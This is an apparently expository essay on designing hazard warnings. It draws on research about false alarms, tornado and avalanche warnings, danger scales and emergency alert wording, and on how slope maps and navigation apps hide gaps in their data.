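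Showing people the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms, which had only a modest effect. Among people who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, which could easily be chance. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved $59 a night, and people followed the advice more closely. Those who saw both still did worse than if they had strictly followed the 20% advice, which would have cost them $920 a night.

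The experiment only covered a range from 53% to 68% false, so it can't show what happens at the 92% in the slope example. Changing the threshold also changed false alarms and misses together. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2024) separated them in an online game with people in the UK. In each of ten seasons, players saw a stated chance of extreme weather, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and decided how many of their 500 points to spend on protection. For the first nine seasons, some players got accurate forecasts, some got forecasts with many false alarms (in about 47% of seasons, compared with 14%), and some got forecasts with equally many misses. In the tenth season, all forecasts were accurate.

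Players who had seen many false alarms paid less for protection when warned, which is the cry-wolf effect. Players who had seen many misses paid more, whether or not they were warned. Both effects were small compared with the effect of the stated chance, which people kept responding to whatever their history. However, the forecasts with many false alarms exaggerated the danger, such as by showing a true 15% chance as 60%. A guide that warns at a low chance and states that chance accurately might lose less trust than these forecasts did.

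### The tornado studies

Most of the field evidence comes from tornado warnings. Forecasters decide when to issue them, but the people who receive them face the same problem as users of an automated guide, because about three in four warnings are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. With other factors held equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the local false-alarm ratio was higher. A one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries, about as large as the effect of how early warnings came. They concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

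For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010 and asked people what they had done. For each ten-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Only 11% of the sampled numbers led to an interview, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

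Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such harm. They surveyed 4,162 people online in 12 southeastern states in the summer of 2016. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether its residents reported having acted on a past warning. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, with odds about 1% higher for each extra point. Asked how they would behave after a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. Lim and colleagues advise forecasters to issue the warning when they are undecided.

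Part of the conflict comes from what each team measured. The false alarm ratio that people perceive has almost nothing to do with the real one. In the southeastern surveys, people put it at 39% on average, when the average for their counties was 87% to 88%. Nearly two-thirds of Trainor and colleagues' interviewees rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10. The interviewees also defined the term differently, with 41% describing a false alarm as a forecast that did not come true and 35% as a warning that nobody should have given. A perceived ratio may also reflect behaviour instead of causing it, since someone who goes down to the basement at every warning has more reason to remember the times when nothing came.

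The studies also measure different outcomes. Casualty counts include people who died, whom no survey can reach, but they also depend on housing and storm strength. Reports of past behaviour depend on memory, so Trainor and colleagues called people within weeks. Statements about what someone would do next time are the weakest evidence, because people may give the answer that sounds responsible.

Where people live may matter most. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the forecasts people receive varies by region, and so do income, background danger and attitudes to risk. The 804 people in the telephone study lived in 17 areas, so anything else that differed between those areas could have produced the same pattern. In the southeastern surveys, an effect could be hard to detect because there were so few warnings. A county there had about a dozen tornado warnings in five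 years, and about 30% of respondents lived in a county where every one was false, so the recorded false-alarm ratio is only a rough measure of how reliable the warnings are.

The slope example can be compared with these numbers only roughly. Moving from the higher threshold to the lower one raised the false-alarm ratio by 12 points, from 80% to 92%. On Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action, that rise would reduce responses by at most about a fifth, well below the 35% that would cancel the advantage of warning early. On their estimate for sheltering, the reduction could exceed 35% if few people responded to begin with. The lower threshold therefore looks better, though not by a safe margin.

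A newer study for the US government, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), examined the agency's tornado warnings. The agency aims for a false-alarm ratio of at most 71%, and it met that goal in 9 of the 12 years after 2011. Over the same period it missed its goals of detecting at least 72% of tornadoes and warning people at least 13 minutes ahead. Bewley and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they cite research suggesting that forecasters began to demand stronger evidence after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011 in order to cut false alarms. The agency issued fewer warnings, more tornadoes struck without one, and people had less time to take cover.

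Nobody knows whether the public responded better in return, because the NWS's parent agency does not assess how tornado watches and warnings affect what people do. The episode shows the risk of giving forecasters a target for false alarms. Unless the forecasts improve, they can meet it only by missing more tornadoes, however much harm a miss does.

### One threshold, several, or the user's own

A single threshold is the simplest design and is easy to learn, but it fits only people whose costs and losses resemble those the designer assumed. Suppose a second skier is on short slopes above flat ground, where she rates the loss from getting caught at 20 instead of 200. Her threshold is 5%, so she should ski the slopes with a 4% risk. Her total cost per 1,000 slopes would be 280 if the guide marked the two riskier groups and 250 if it marked only the riskiest. Marking only the riskiest group therefore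 suits her, but it is the wrong setting for the first skier.

Tornado warnings have the same problem. A family in a solid house can shelter where it is, but the official advice to people in mobile homes is to go somewhere else, which takes longer and may expose them to the storm on the way. LeClerc similarly objects to tuning the threshold to win compliance, because at best this imposes somebody else's tolerance for risk on users, and at worst it misleads them.

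Graded warnings use several thresholds, each tied to a different precaution. The US National Weather Service issues tornado watches for counties, and warnings and emergencies for the smaller area under threat. A slope app could add an amber mark that means "ski one at a time", which leaves companions free to dig out anyone who gets buried. If an avalanche counts as a loss of 200 and skiing one at a time halves the expected loss but adds 0.1 for the inconvenience, the precaution is worthwhile when the chance of an avalanche, p, is above 0.1%. Its total expected loss is 0.1 + 100p, compared with a loss of 1 for turning back, so turning back is the better choice only above 0.9%. Without the amber mark, that threshold was 0.5%.

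Graded warnings help only if each grade calls for a different action and people can tell the grades apart. Claiborne could not distinguish a flash flood warning from a missing-child alert by sound. The lowest grade will produce the most false alarms, so the precaution it calls for should be easy enough that people don't mind repeating it.

The third design lets users set the threshold. An app could ask how many needless detours they would accept to avoid one avalanche, since few people could name a percentage. An answer of 199 means a threshold of 0.5%, and an answer of 19 means 5%. This allows for differences between users, and it fits the finding that people respond to stated chances even after a run of bad forecasts.

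It also lets a user who is tired of false alarms raise the threshold until the app hardly ever warns. Many Texans have opted out of phone alerts, which has the same effect. A designer could let users lower the threshold freely but limit how far they can raise it, since companions and rescuers share the risk. A beginner who has no basis for choosing needs a cautious default.

A personal threshold also works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In the reliability table, only 20% of the slopes that the app gave a 40% chance of being unstable were unstable. A user who set the threshold at 30% would get red marks on slopes she would have chosen to ski. If the app understated the risk instead, it would leave slopes unmarked that she had asked it to flag. None of the experiments or surveys described here tested a guide that let users choose their own threshold, so how well people would choose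 is unknown.

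## Stating the forecast and its uncertainty

Even a well-timed warning fails if people misread it. Suppose the slope app estimates a 2% chance of an avalanche on a slope. Its designers could show the skier an instruction ("Turn back"), a danger level ("3 out of 5"), a chance in words ("An avalanche is possible"), a number ("2%"), or a number and an instruction ("2% chance of an avalanche. Turn back."). The same model could produce all five, but people respond to them differently.

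### Instructions and numbers

A bare instruction is quick to read and needs no arithmetic, which helps someone who is cold, frightened or new to the mountains. However, it applies one cost-loss threshold to everyone and hides whether the model's estimate was 1% or 40%. A probability lets each skier apply her own threshold, if she knows what that threshold is.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) compared probability forecasts with recommendations in a game played by 240 American students. In each of 100 rounds, a player either risked losing 100 tokens or paid a fixed cost to avoid the risk. The cost was 75 tokens for half the players and 25 for the rest. The chance of a loss changed every round and averaged 50%. Some players knew only that average, while others also saw the chance for the round, a recommendation, or both. The recommendation followed the cost-loss rule, so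 it advised paying when the chance of a loss was above 75% for players with the 75-token cost and above 25% for the others.

A player who knows only the average does best by always taking the risk when protection costs 75 and always paying for protection when it costs 25. Bolton and Katok call this the status quo action. The opposite choice, the siren action, makes sense only when the forecast for that round justifies it. The table shows how often players made each choice when it was the better one on average. The first figure in each cell is for a cost of 75 and the second for a cost of 25.

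| What players saw | Status quo action, when better | Siren action, when better |
|---|---|---|
| Only the average | 77% / 70% | 22% / 28% |
| Recommendation | 86% / 87% | 62% / 68% |
| Chance | 81% / 78% | 88% / 94% |
| Both | 83% / 83% | 82% / 91% |

People were more likely to keep to their usual choice when given a recommendation, and more likely to abandon it when given numbers. A ski tourer who has climbed for three hours already plans to ski down, so a warning to turn back asks her to abandon her choice, which is where a recommendation without numbers did worst.

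Bolton and Katok trace the difference largely to the cry-wolf effect. A recommendation doesn't show uncertainty, so it looks like a mistake when it turns out badly. The more false alarms players had seen, the less willing they were to take the siren action when the forecast favoured it. This effect was more than 50% larger among players who saw only recommendations. False alarms did not make players less likely to follow a forecast that favoured the status quo, presumably because players who stop heeding forecasts return to the status quo anyway.

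Players who saw both the chance and the recommendation came close to the best result in each column but topped neither. The combination is attractive mainly because it does well in both columns. Assuming the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, three rounds in four called for the status quo action, and players who saw both chose correctly in about 84% of rounds. That is slightly more than the 82% for the chance alone and 81% for the recommendation alone. LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment also favoured showing the chance beside the advice.

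Bolton and Katok then tested whether an explanation could replace the number. In a new group of 118 students, they told some how the recommendation weighed the cost against the expected loss. The explanation slightly weakened the cry-wolf effect but did not clearly improve players' choices. Showing the chance did make players more likely to switch when they should. So a settings page explaining how the app decides would be a poor substitute for the number in the warning.

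Players in the game faced a loss in about half the rounds, whereas an avalanche warning may concern a chance of 2%. That is four times the threshold for the skier who would lose the value of 200 runs by getting caught, but it looks negligible on a screen. An instruction beside the figure makes clear that a small chance can still be too high. The designers could also show that skiing ten such slopes carries about an 18% chance of at least one avalanche. They also need to state what the 2% refers to, because "2% avalanche risk" could mean the chance that this skier sets one off or the chance that one comes down somewhere in the valley.

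### Danger levels

A danger level reduces a forecast to one digit that people can remember and compare from day to day. Streicher, Hummel and colleagues (2024), in *The German Alpine Club (DAV) Ski Touring Study*, interviewed ski touring groups in the car parks of two Austrian touring areas. About 91% of the groups they asked could name the day's danger level, but only 51% could name the slope directions where the bulletin had placed the danger, 43% the elevation and 24% the steepness.

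A skier who knows only the avalanche danger level is missing the elevations and slope directions listed in the bulletin, which matter more than a one-level difference in danger. Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues (2021), in *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk*, compared 784 accidents with more than two million points from the GPS tracks of Swiss ski tourers. Risk rose fourfold from level 1 to level 2 and fourfold again from level 2 to level 3. At levels 2 and 3, it was nearly six times as high at the elevations and on the slope directions listed in the bulletin as elsewhere.

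Most people also misjudge the steps between levels. For *A user perspective on the avalanche danger scale*, Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,195 winter recreationists in Canada and the United States, who rated the severity of each level on a slider from 0 to 100. Of the 2,684 usable responses, about 65% had roughly equal steps and 28% had steps that shrank towards the top. Only 7% had steps that grew, although the studies Morgan and colleagues reviewed found that each level is two to four times as severe as the one below. Someone who counts level 1 as one unit of danger and adds one unit per level would think level 3 three times as dangerous as level 1, when on the Swiss figures it is sixteen times as dangerous.

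People with professional avalanche training were no more likely than others to draw steps that grow from one level to the next. Morgan and colleagues suspect that the scale's design encourages people to misread the steps as equal, because its numbers rise by one and its coloured blocks are all the same size.

Whether the misreading leads to bad decisions is less clear. How people drew the scale did not predict how they planned to use it. About 91% reported staying out of the backcountry at level 5, and 62% at both level 4 and level 5. Morgan and colleagues suggest that people may rely more on the short travel advice printed with each level than on their sense of how the levels compare. However, these were reported habits. Streicher and colleagues recorded what groups did on their tours and found no link between knowing the bulletin and taking fewer risks.

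The level names also confuse some people. In North America, level 3 is "Considerable" and level 4 is "High". Morgan and colleagues asked people who did not normally read avalanche bulletins to put the five names in order. Of the 35 who gave complete answers, nine got the order wrong, and seven of those misplaced "Considerable". An earlier survey that Morgan and colleagues cite found that people chose safer terrain at level 3 when given new descriptions of the levels, but went back to their old choices when the descriptions appeared with the familiar names.

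One proposed remedy is to drop level 5, which would move "Considerable" into the upper half of a four-level scale. The Canadian evidence supports this because forecasters in three regions of the Rockies almost never used level 5, and when they did, the next day's assessment usually differed. But warning services would have to retrain their users and replace signs, courses and planning tools built around five levels.

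The five-level European avalanche danger scale is under revision. In EAWS's *Whether you're a beginner or an avalanche expert, your opinion counts*, the warning services aim for anyone to see at once that a higher level means greater danger. Morgan and colleagues' participants mostly understood this, but they missed how much greater the danger becomes. A warning could state the increase in a few words, such as "about four times the risk of level 2".

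### Words for chance

Probability words such as "likely" read naturally and don't suggest more precision than the model has, but people interpret them differently. Morgan and colleagues cite research showing that even avalanche professionals disagree widely about what "unlikely", "possible", "likely" and "very likely" mean.

Reassuring phrases can also mislead. SLF's *Thank you 18000 times!*, a note from the Swiss avalanche institute, reports early results from the survey for the new European scale, which drew more than 18,000 responses. When forecasters describe a "generally safe avalanche situation", they mean that avalanches are very unlikely but still possible. Between one and two respondents in ten did not read it that way. About 10% also thought that a small avalanche, which usually only carries a person along, could not be fatal. Almost everyone understood that an avalanche able to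 bury a person could kill. The respondents had volunteered for a survey about avalanche language, so beginners may misread these phrases more often.

Morgan and colleagues cite studies of climate reports in which readers interpreted words for probability, such as "unlikely", more accurately when the text also gave a number. In the slope app, "unlikely (about 1 in 200)" would keep the natural phrasing and remove most of the guesswork.

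### Forecasts that change from day to day

Forecasters sometimes hesitate to change a forecast they have already issued because they fear the public will trust them less. In October 2016, they warned western Washington of destructive winds for the coming Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they did not immediately lower the public forecast. The extreme winds never arrived, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

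Burgeno (2022), in *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust*, tested whether that fear is justified. Students advised schools whether to close for snow, with six inches as the limit. They saw a Monday and a Tuesday forecast for Wednesday, made their choice, learned how much snow fell, and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. Burgeno varied whether Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's and whether it matched the snow that fell. The first three experiments, which she ran with her supervisor Susan Joslyn, gave these results:

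| Experiment | People analysed | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 162 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 158 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Changing the forecast reduced trust somewhat, but less than being wrong did. In two experiments, people trusted a forecast that changed and turned out right more than one that stayed the same and turned out wrong, which is the choice forecasters actually face. In the third, the difference was in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

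People also responded sensibly when the forecast changed. Their own snow estimates followed Tuesday's forecast far more closely than Monday's. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they closed the schools 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% of the time if it had been the same. They apparently took the change as a sign of uncertainty and became more cautious.

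In the first experiment, half the participants also saw the chance of six or more inches, but this did not help them. The stated chances ran from 30% to 60%, but six inches or more fell half the time at every stated chance, so the numbers were uninformative. In a fourth experiment, based on real forecasts, Burgeno supplied reliable chances, and people made better decisions with them. Whether a number improves a warning therefore depends on its calibration, so a slope app gains little by displaying poorly calibrated ones.

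### What a short alert must contain

An alert on a locked phone has to work for someone who has never heard of the danger and has only a few seconds to read. It should name the sender, the hazard, the place, the time and the action to take.

Two alerts in Austin, Texas, in May 2026 confused people because some of these were missing. KUT News' *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* reports that nearly 52,000 people received a message to shelter in place because of a "dangerous violent person with warrants". The message contained a link and did not mention Austin or say which neighbourhoods were at risk, and some people took it for spam. Days later, more than 1,300 people in another part of the city received an order to "evacuate immediately". About an hour afterwards, a second message contradicted it by announcing the end of an order to shelter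 in place. One resident who was about to leave work asked in a neighbourhood chat whether it was still possible to go home.

Police officers had sent both alerts without consulting the city's emergency communication staff. Jim Redick, who helps manage the city's alert system, told KUT News that a message should identify its sender, explain the situation briefly, and tell people how to protect themselves and where to find out more. When the police coordinated with his office before an alert about a shooting spree on 17 May, the message named the areas to avoid and explained how to get updates.

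Olson, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Hazard Naming in Wireless Emergency Alerts*, showed 579 residents of Sacramento, California, alerts about a civil disturbance, a dam failure or a wildfire. Only some of the alerts named the hazard and its cues. For all three hazards, naming it improved people's understanding and their opinion of the organisation that sent the alert. In the wildfire case, it also made people who thought the recommended action would be difficult more confident that they could carry it out. The study measured perceptions rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show that more people would have left in time.

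Every detail added to an alert takes time to write. Martin Ritchey, who heads emergency communications for the regional body that runs the Austin system, told KUT News that delaying a message or not sending one "can be even worse than sending a bad message". Templates reduce this conflict between detail and speed. Staff can settle the sender's name, the standard actions and the order of the sentences in advance, then fill in only the place, time and hazard during an emergency. The Austin police have promised to write more templates. In a fully automatic guide, such as an earthquake alert, software fills in the blanks, so the wording has to be right before an earthquake happens.

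### Alerts drafted with AI

Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information when they write alerts. Chatbots write fluently, so managers may want to use them to draft alerts. Most of their agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but experts, including Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama, believe that many staff already use it.

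Bittle reports that after Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, an Alabama county's emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic made by a chatbot. It showed where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. A meteorologist alerted Myers, who told Bittle that the manager had wanted local partners to focus on the county's risk.

The case shows the difference between asking a chatbot to word a forecast and asking it to supply one. If a manager asks for an official forecast in plainer language, anyone can check the result by comparing the hazard, place, time and action with the original, but it takes a meteorologist to check a chatbot's own prediction of where the wind will strike. A template is safer still because it cannot invent a threatened area, though it can't adapt to situations its writers did not foresee. A sensible division of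 work would have the forecasting service supply the facts, a template hold them, and the chatbot at most suggest simpler phrasing for a person to approve.

### Whether to overstate the danger

The Alabama graphic was wrong by accident, but it was meant to get people to pay attention, which raises the question of whether a guide may exaggerate on purpose. One reason to do so is that a needless detour is less harmful than an avalanche. Many people also fail to act on accurate advice. In Bolton and Katok's game, players who saw only the recommendation ignored it about a third of the time when it called for the siren action. And if most people think the danger levels rise in equal steps, exaggerating level 3 might merely correct their mistake.

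If the slope app doubles every chance it shows, a skier who turns back at 1% will turn back when the true chance is 0.5%, so the app has halved her threshold without her knowledge. Its designers could have done this openly by turning slopes red at 0.5% and explaining why. The exaggeration also stops working once she discovers it, because she can then halve every number she sees.

Uneven exaggeration does more damage because users can't correct for it. When every option carries some risk, people need to know which risk is greater. Suppose the app shows a popular slope with a true chance of 1% as 3%, to keep beginners away, and correctly shows the slope next to it as 2%. A skier who picks the slope with the lower figure will take the more dangerous one. Exaggeration can also drive people out of a safe house and onto flooded roads.

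Theory suggests that exaggeration weakens a guide's influence. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, analyse a platform that gives a customer probability forecasts and may be penalised for misstating them. The customer responds less to the forecasts when the penalty is small, but when it is large, the platform can do as well as if it had committed to a forecasting rule in advance. Rules that penalise a guide for exaggerating can therefore make people more likely to heed it.

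Experiments also suggest that inflated forecasts weaken later responses, but the effect was slight in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' game, and an inflated number would probably still prompt people to act the first time. The lost-credibility argument against exaggeration is therefore weakest for a warning that someone receives once in a lifetime, such as one about a failing dam. Even then, people who will need the next warning can hear about the exaggeration.

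Misleading people for a good cause can also backfire on the organisation that does it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization advised the public against wearing masks, partly to save them for health workers. Burgeno argues that it should have told people the slightly more complicated truth, that masks helped but health workers needed them first. Because it didn't, it was open to later criticism for being inaccurate and inconsistent.

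Forecasters can instead publicize an accurate warning more widely. In February 2026, when heavy snow fell on a weak snowpack, the Colorado Avalanche Information Center issued special advisories on 11 days and called newspapers and television stations. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that the state had no avalanche deaths by the end of the month. In a survey of 357 people afterwards, 92% of those who had travelled in the backcountry during the dangerous period said avalanche conditions had influenced their plans, and 70% had avoided slopes facing the directions named in the warnings. Many respondents already followed the centre, so the survey provides little evidence about people who don't, and the low death toll may have had other causes.

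*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) seems at first to support giving people misstated probabilities. It reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised first with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally took a test without either. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. A second saw corrected, well-calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no predictions.

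The first group's calibration error, where 0 is perfect, fell from about 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups' errors hardly changed. The novices had started out far too certain, giving almost half their answers as 10% or less or 90% or more, and they learned from the cautious display to be less extreme. They did not become clearly better than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones.

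This result does not support exaggerating danger. The helpful display understated the AI's certainty, whereas an alarmist guide overstates it, and the novices benefited later, when they were judging alone. The experiment did not test whether misstated probabilities improve the decisions of people who have to act on them. It does suggest that an avalanche course could deliberately understate the AI's certainty while beginners practise on photographs of slopes, as long as it tells them so. The app they use on the mountain would still give its best estimate.

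### One warning, written twice

An invented avalanche service wants to warn skiers on a Tuesday morning. Here is a bad version:

> WARNING! Considerable avalanche danger in the region. Avalanches possible. Extreme caution advised. Click the link for details.

It names no sender, day or slopes. "Considerable" and "possible" mean different things to different people, and "extreme" is also the name of a higher danger level. "Caution" could mean anything from staying at home to skiing one at a time, and the link makes the message look like spam. A better version would be:

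> Karsk Valley Avalanche Service, Tuesday 6 am. Today, skiers can set off avalanches big enough to bury a person on north- and east-facing slopes above 2,000 metres. The chance of setting one off on a steep run there is about 2% (1 in 50). Stay off slopes steeper than 30 degrees and out from underneath them. The danger level is 3 of 5, which means about four times the risk of level 2. We raised it from level 2 yesterday after heavy snow. The next update will be in this app at 5 pm.

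The order matters because a skier who stops after the fourth sentence already knows the hazard, the place, the chance and what to do. The service should print the 2% only if it has tested its model against what happened on similar slopes. Otherwise, it should leave that sentence out and keep the rest.

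## Showing what the guide does not know

Even a well-tested probability is an average over many places. In the earlier reliability table, the slope app rated 800 slopes at 0.5%, and 4 of them were unstable. Suppose that 40 of those slopes lie behind a ridge where the wind piles up snow, that the app has no wind measurements there, and that 3 of the 4 unstable slopes are among the 40. The rating is still calibrated across all 800 slopes, but a skier behind the ridge faces a 7.5% chance that her slope is unstable, fifteen times the figure on her screen, while the chance on the other 760 slopes is about 0.13%.

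Gaps like this have several causes, and few of them are visible to the user:

| Gap | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | The database holds the line of a track but not its surface | An ordinary road |
| Coarse resolution | The map stores one height for each 30-metre square | A smooth slope where there is a small cliff |
| Stale data | A landslide cut the path last week | A route along the path |
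| Failed sensor | Ice has jammed a wind gauge | No wind |
| Input the guide never takes in | A route planner has no snow data | The summer route, in January |

### What navigation disasters have in common

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, made the first systematic study of disasters involving navigation devices and map apps. They contacted police departments and national safety agencies and found that nobody kept a record of such cases, so they used news reports, as public health researchers do when there are no official data. They searched a news database for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and, after removing opinion columns and duplicates, found 158 incidents, in which 52 people had died.

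Two coders with degrees in both geography and computer science sorted the incidents. They drew up the categories together and both coded the same 40 articles as a check. On the technological cause, their agreement scored 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They could identify a cause in 120 of the 158 cases:

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect attributes of a road | 64 |
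| Confusing instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 |
| Wrong place chosen or wrongly located | 15 |
| Missing or incorrect roads | 5 |

The maps nearly always showed the road but often lacked the facts that made it dangerous. Thirty of the 64 attribute cases concerned physical characteristics such as surface and width, and another 17 the clearance under bridges. In their summary, Lin and colleagues attribute over 24% of incidents to missing data on road characteristics. That percentage counts the 30 cases against the 120 incidents with a known cause, and they are 19% of all 158 incidents.

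A Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route through Nevada, which included a little-maintained road. They were stuck for 49 days, and the husband died. A British family in Australia took an apparent shortcut on an unsealed road that heavy rain had turned to mud, and spent four days there. Both routes existed, but nothing on the device distinguished them from safer ones.

In incidents where the coders could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This may be because local drivers know which roads flood, but people also use navigation more when they are away from home, which would raise that share by itself.

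News reports are an uneven sample. Newspapers favor fatal accidents, so the share of deaths may be too high, but a driver who dies alone may leave no evidence of what the device showed. Almost all the articles (97%) came from five English-speaking countries. Drivers also have a reason to blame the device, and reporters may not check their claims. Above all, nobody counted the journeys that went well, so the study shows how these disasters happen but not how often. Lin and colleagues add that the devices have probably saved many lives.

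Johannes Schöning, a co-author of the study, has since led a project that searched the news in the same way for traffic disruption. His team found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. Half were traffic jams, and a third came from heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads not built for them. The project studied a different kind of harm, so it doesn't show whether newer apps have made the disasters rarer.

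### The digital expert halo

Slope shading on mountain maps can miss short steep sections. This map layer colours the ground by steepness, and ski tourers often use it because slab avalanches seldom start on slopes below about 30 degrees. Software calculates the steepness from a grid of heights, and on a 10-metre grid it typically compares points 20 metres apart. If the ground falls 10 metres over that distance, the map shows 27 degrees, even if the first half slopes at 15 degrees and the second half at 36 degrees, which is steep enough to avalanche.

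In *From Human Factors to Human-Technology Factors* (2026), Björn Hartmann, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jason Smith, a ski guide, call the undeserved authority of such data a "digital expert halo". They start from FACETS, the avalanche researcher Ian McCammon's list of mental shortcuts that recur in accidents: familiarity, acceptance, commitment, expert halo, tracks or scarcity, and social facilitation. The expert halo is a group's tendency to defer to whoever seems most experienced. Hartmann and Smith argue that people can defer to a screen in the same way, even when a weather sensor has stopped working or the map is too coarse to show a cliff.

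One of their examples is an accident in Colorado in January 2019. Five students and an instructor from the Silverton Avalanche School had spent hours the evening before planning a tour that avoided avalanche terrain. For the descent they chose a narrow strip that the mapping tools showed as 29 degrees or less. The slope avalanched, and a student died. Investigators measured 32 to 34 degrees there. According to the Colorado Avalanche Information Center's *Accident Report*, the group did not measure the slope before skiing it, and might have found the discrepancy if they had.

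The report cites research that found typical errors of 4 degrees either way on a 10-metre grid. A reading of 29 degrees could easily mean 33, so a skier who wants to stay below 30 should look for terrain that reads 26 or less. The map was only part of the problem. The investigators also criticised the group for putting several people on the slope at once and for travelling on snow connected to steeper slopes, when the forecast had warned that skiers could trigger avalanches from a distance.

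Six years later, four friends near Radio Tower Peak in Wyoming strayed from their planned route and used their mapping apps to find a way around that seemed to avoid steep ground. As they crossed a gully, the slope above them avalanched. One died and another was seriously injured. Bridger-Teton Avalanche Center's *Radio Tower Peak Avalanche Accident* (2025) explains that a map with 10-metre resolution may not show a 9-metre cliff. The group's map made both the cliff bands above the route and a small gully wall directly in their path look less steep than they were.

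A better map might not have saved them. All three survivors had noticed that the ground above was getting steeper than 30 degrees, but none of them mentioned it. The avalanche centre suggests they may have been committed to their new plan, and commitment is another of the FACETS traps. It also points out that the forecast had warned of avalanches triggered from below, so the route was in avalanche terrain however gentle the ground was under their skis.

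Slope shading also protects people, and two accidents can't show how often it misleads them. Hartmann and Smith describe an avalanche educator who added shading to a map of a popular tour reputed to be safe and found that the usual route passed beneath several avalanche paths. They list 16 ways technology might weaken or strengthen the traps, but they say that many of the links are only suggestive, that some attempts to establish a causal link have failed, and that nobody knows how common most of the effects are.

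### Showing the age and coverage of the data

The same colour on a slope map can come from data of very different resolutions. Gaia GPS, a navigation app, gives the resolution of its slope layer as 1 to 3 metres in parts of the United States, 10 metres in the rest of the country, 25 metres in Western Europe and 30 metres elsewhere. A single height value may therefore cover one square metre in one valley and 900 in another.

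Zooming also changes how much detail a map shows. onX's *Slope Angle*, a guide to another map app, explains that each pixel gives the average steepness of a square 9.6 metres wide when the user zooms in and 76 metres wide when she zooms out. The app's source data for most of Canada have a resolution of only 25 metres, so even the closest view there looks more detailed than the measurements behind it.

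CalTopo's *lets hear it for more lidar* (2024) describes a map the provider publishes to show where it has high-resolution data. (Lidar measures ground height with laser pulses, usually from an aircraft.) This helps someone planning at a desk, but a skier checking the slope layer on a ridge is unlikely to open a second map to find out how far to trust the first. The app could instead print "10 m grid" in the corner, or draw the slope colours in blocks the same size as the grid squares in the height data.

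Finer data won't remove every uncertainty. CalTopo (2019) warns that the snow surface may lie at a different angle from the ground beneath it, and a wind drift can steepen a slope overnight. For conditions that change by the hour, the age of a reading matters more than its resolution. An app should show when the wind was last measured and remove the reading once it is too old to be useful, because a blank space is less misleading than an outdated reading of calm wind.

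### Leaving a blank or refusing a route

On most hazard maps, the absence of a warning can mean either that the guide rated the place as safe or that it didn't rate it. The slope app could separate the two by shading in grey the 40 slopes behind the ridge where it has no wind data. Only one of the 760 slopes left unmarked would be unstable, so the average risk of an unmarked slope would fall from 0.5% to 0.13%.

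The skier also needs to know what to do about a grey slope. It has no rating, so unless she can assess it herself, she has only the base rate, which is 2% in this example. That is four times her threshold of 0.5%, so she should stay off. But if half the map were grey, she might start ignoring the colour or switch to an app that colours everything.

A navigation app can withhold a route. Lin and colleagues suggest that map providers leave out road segments until they have good data on at least the surface and the clearance height. They also want the software to account for the vehicle and the weather, so that it doesn't send an ordinary car down a dirt track after 20 centimetres of rain.

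Leaving out roads with missing data can also be dangerous. In a wildfire, a dirt track may be the only way out, and a driver needs to know it exists even without knowing its surface. A reasonable compromise is to leave such roads out by default and let users add them after reading what is missing. Schöning's team also wants apps to give drivers more information about each route and let them choose. Lin and colleagues' cases show why drivers need that information when they choose. The couple in Nevada had a choice of routes but no warning about what "shortest" involved.

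### Naming the missing input

A notice is most useful when it states what the guide does not know and how the user can find out. "Steepness here may be 4 degrees higher, so measure it before you ski" would have given the Silverton group a specific check to make at the top of the slope.

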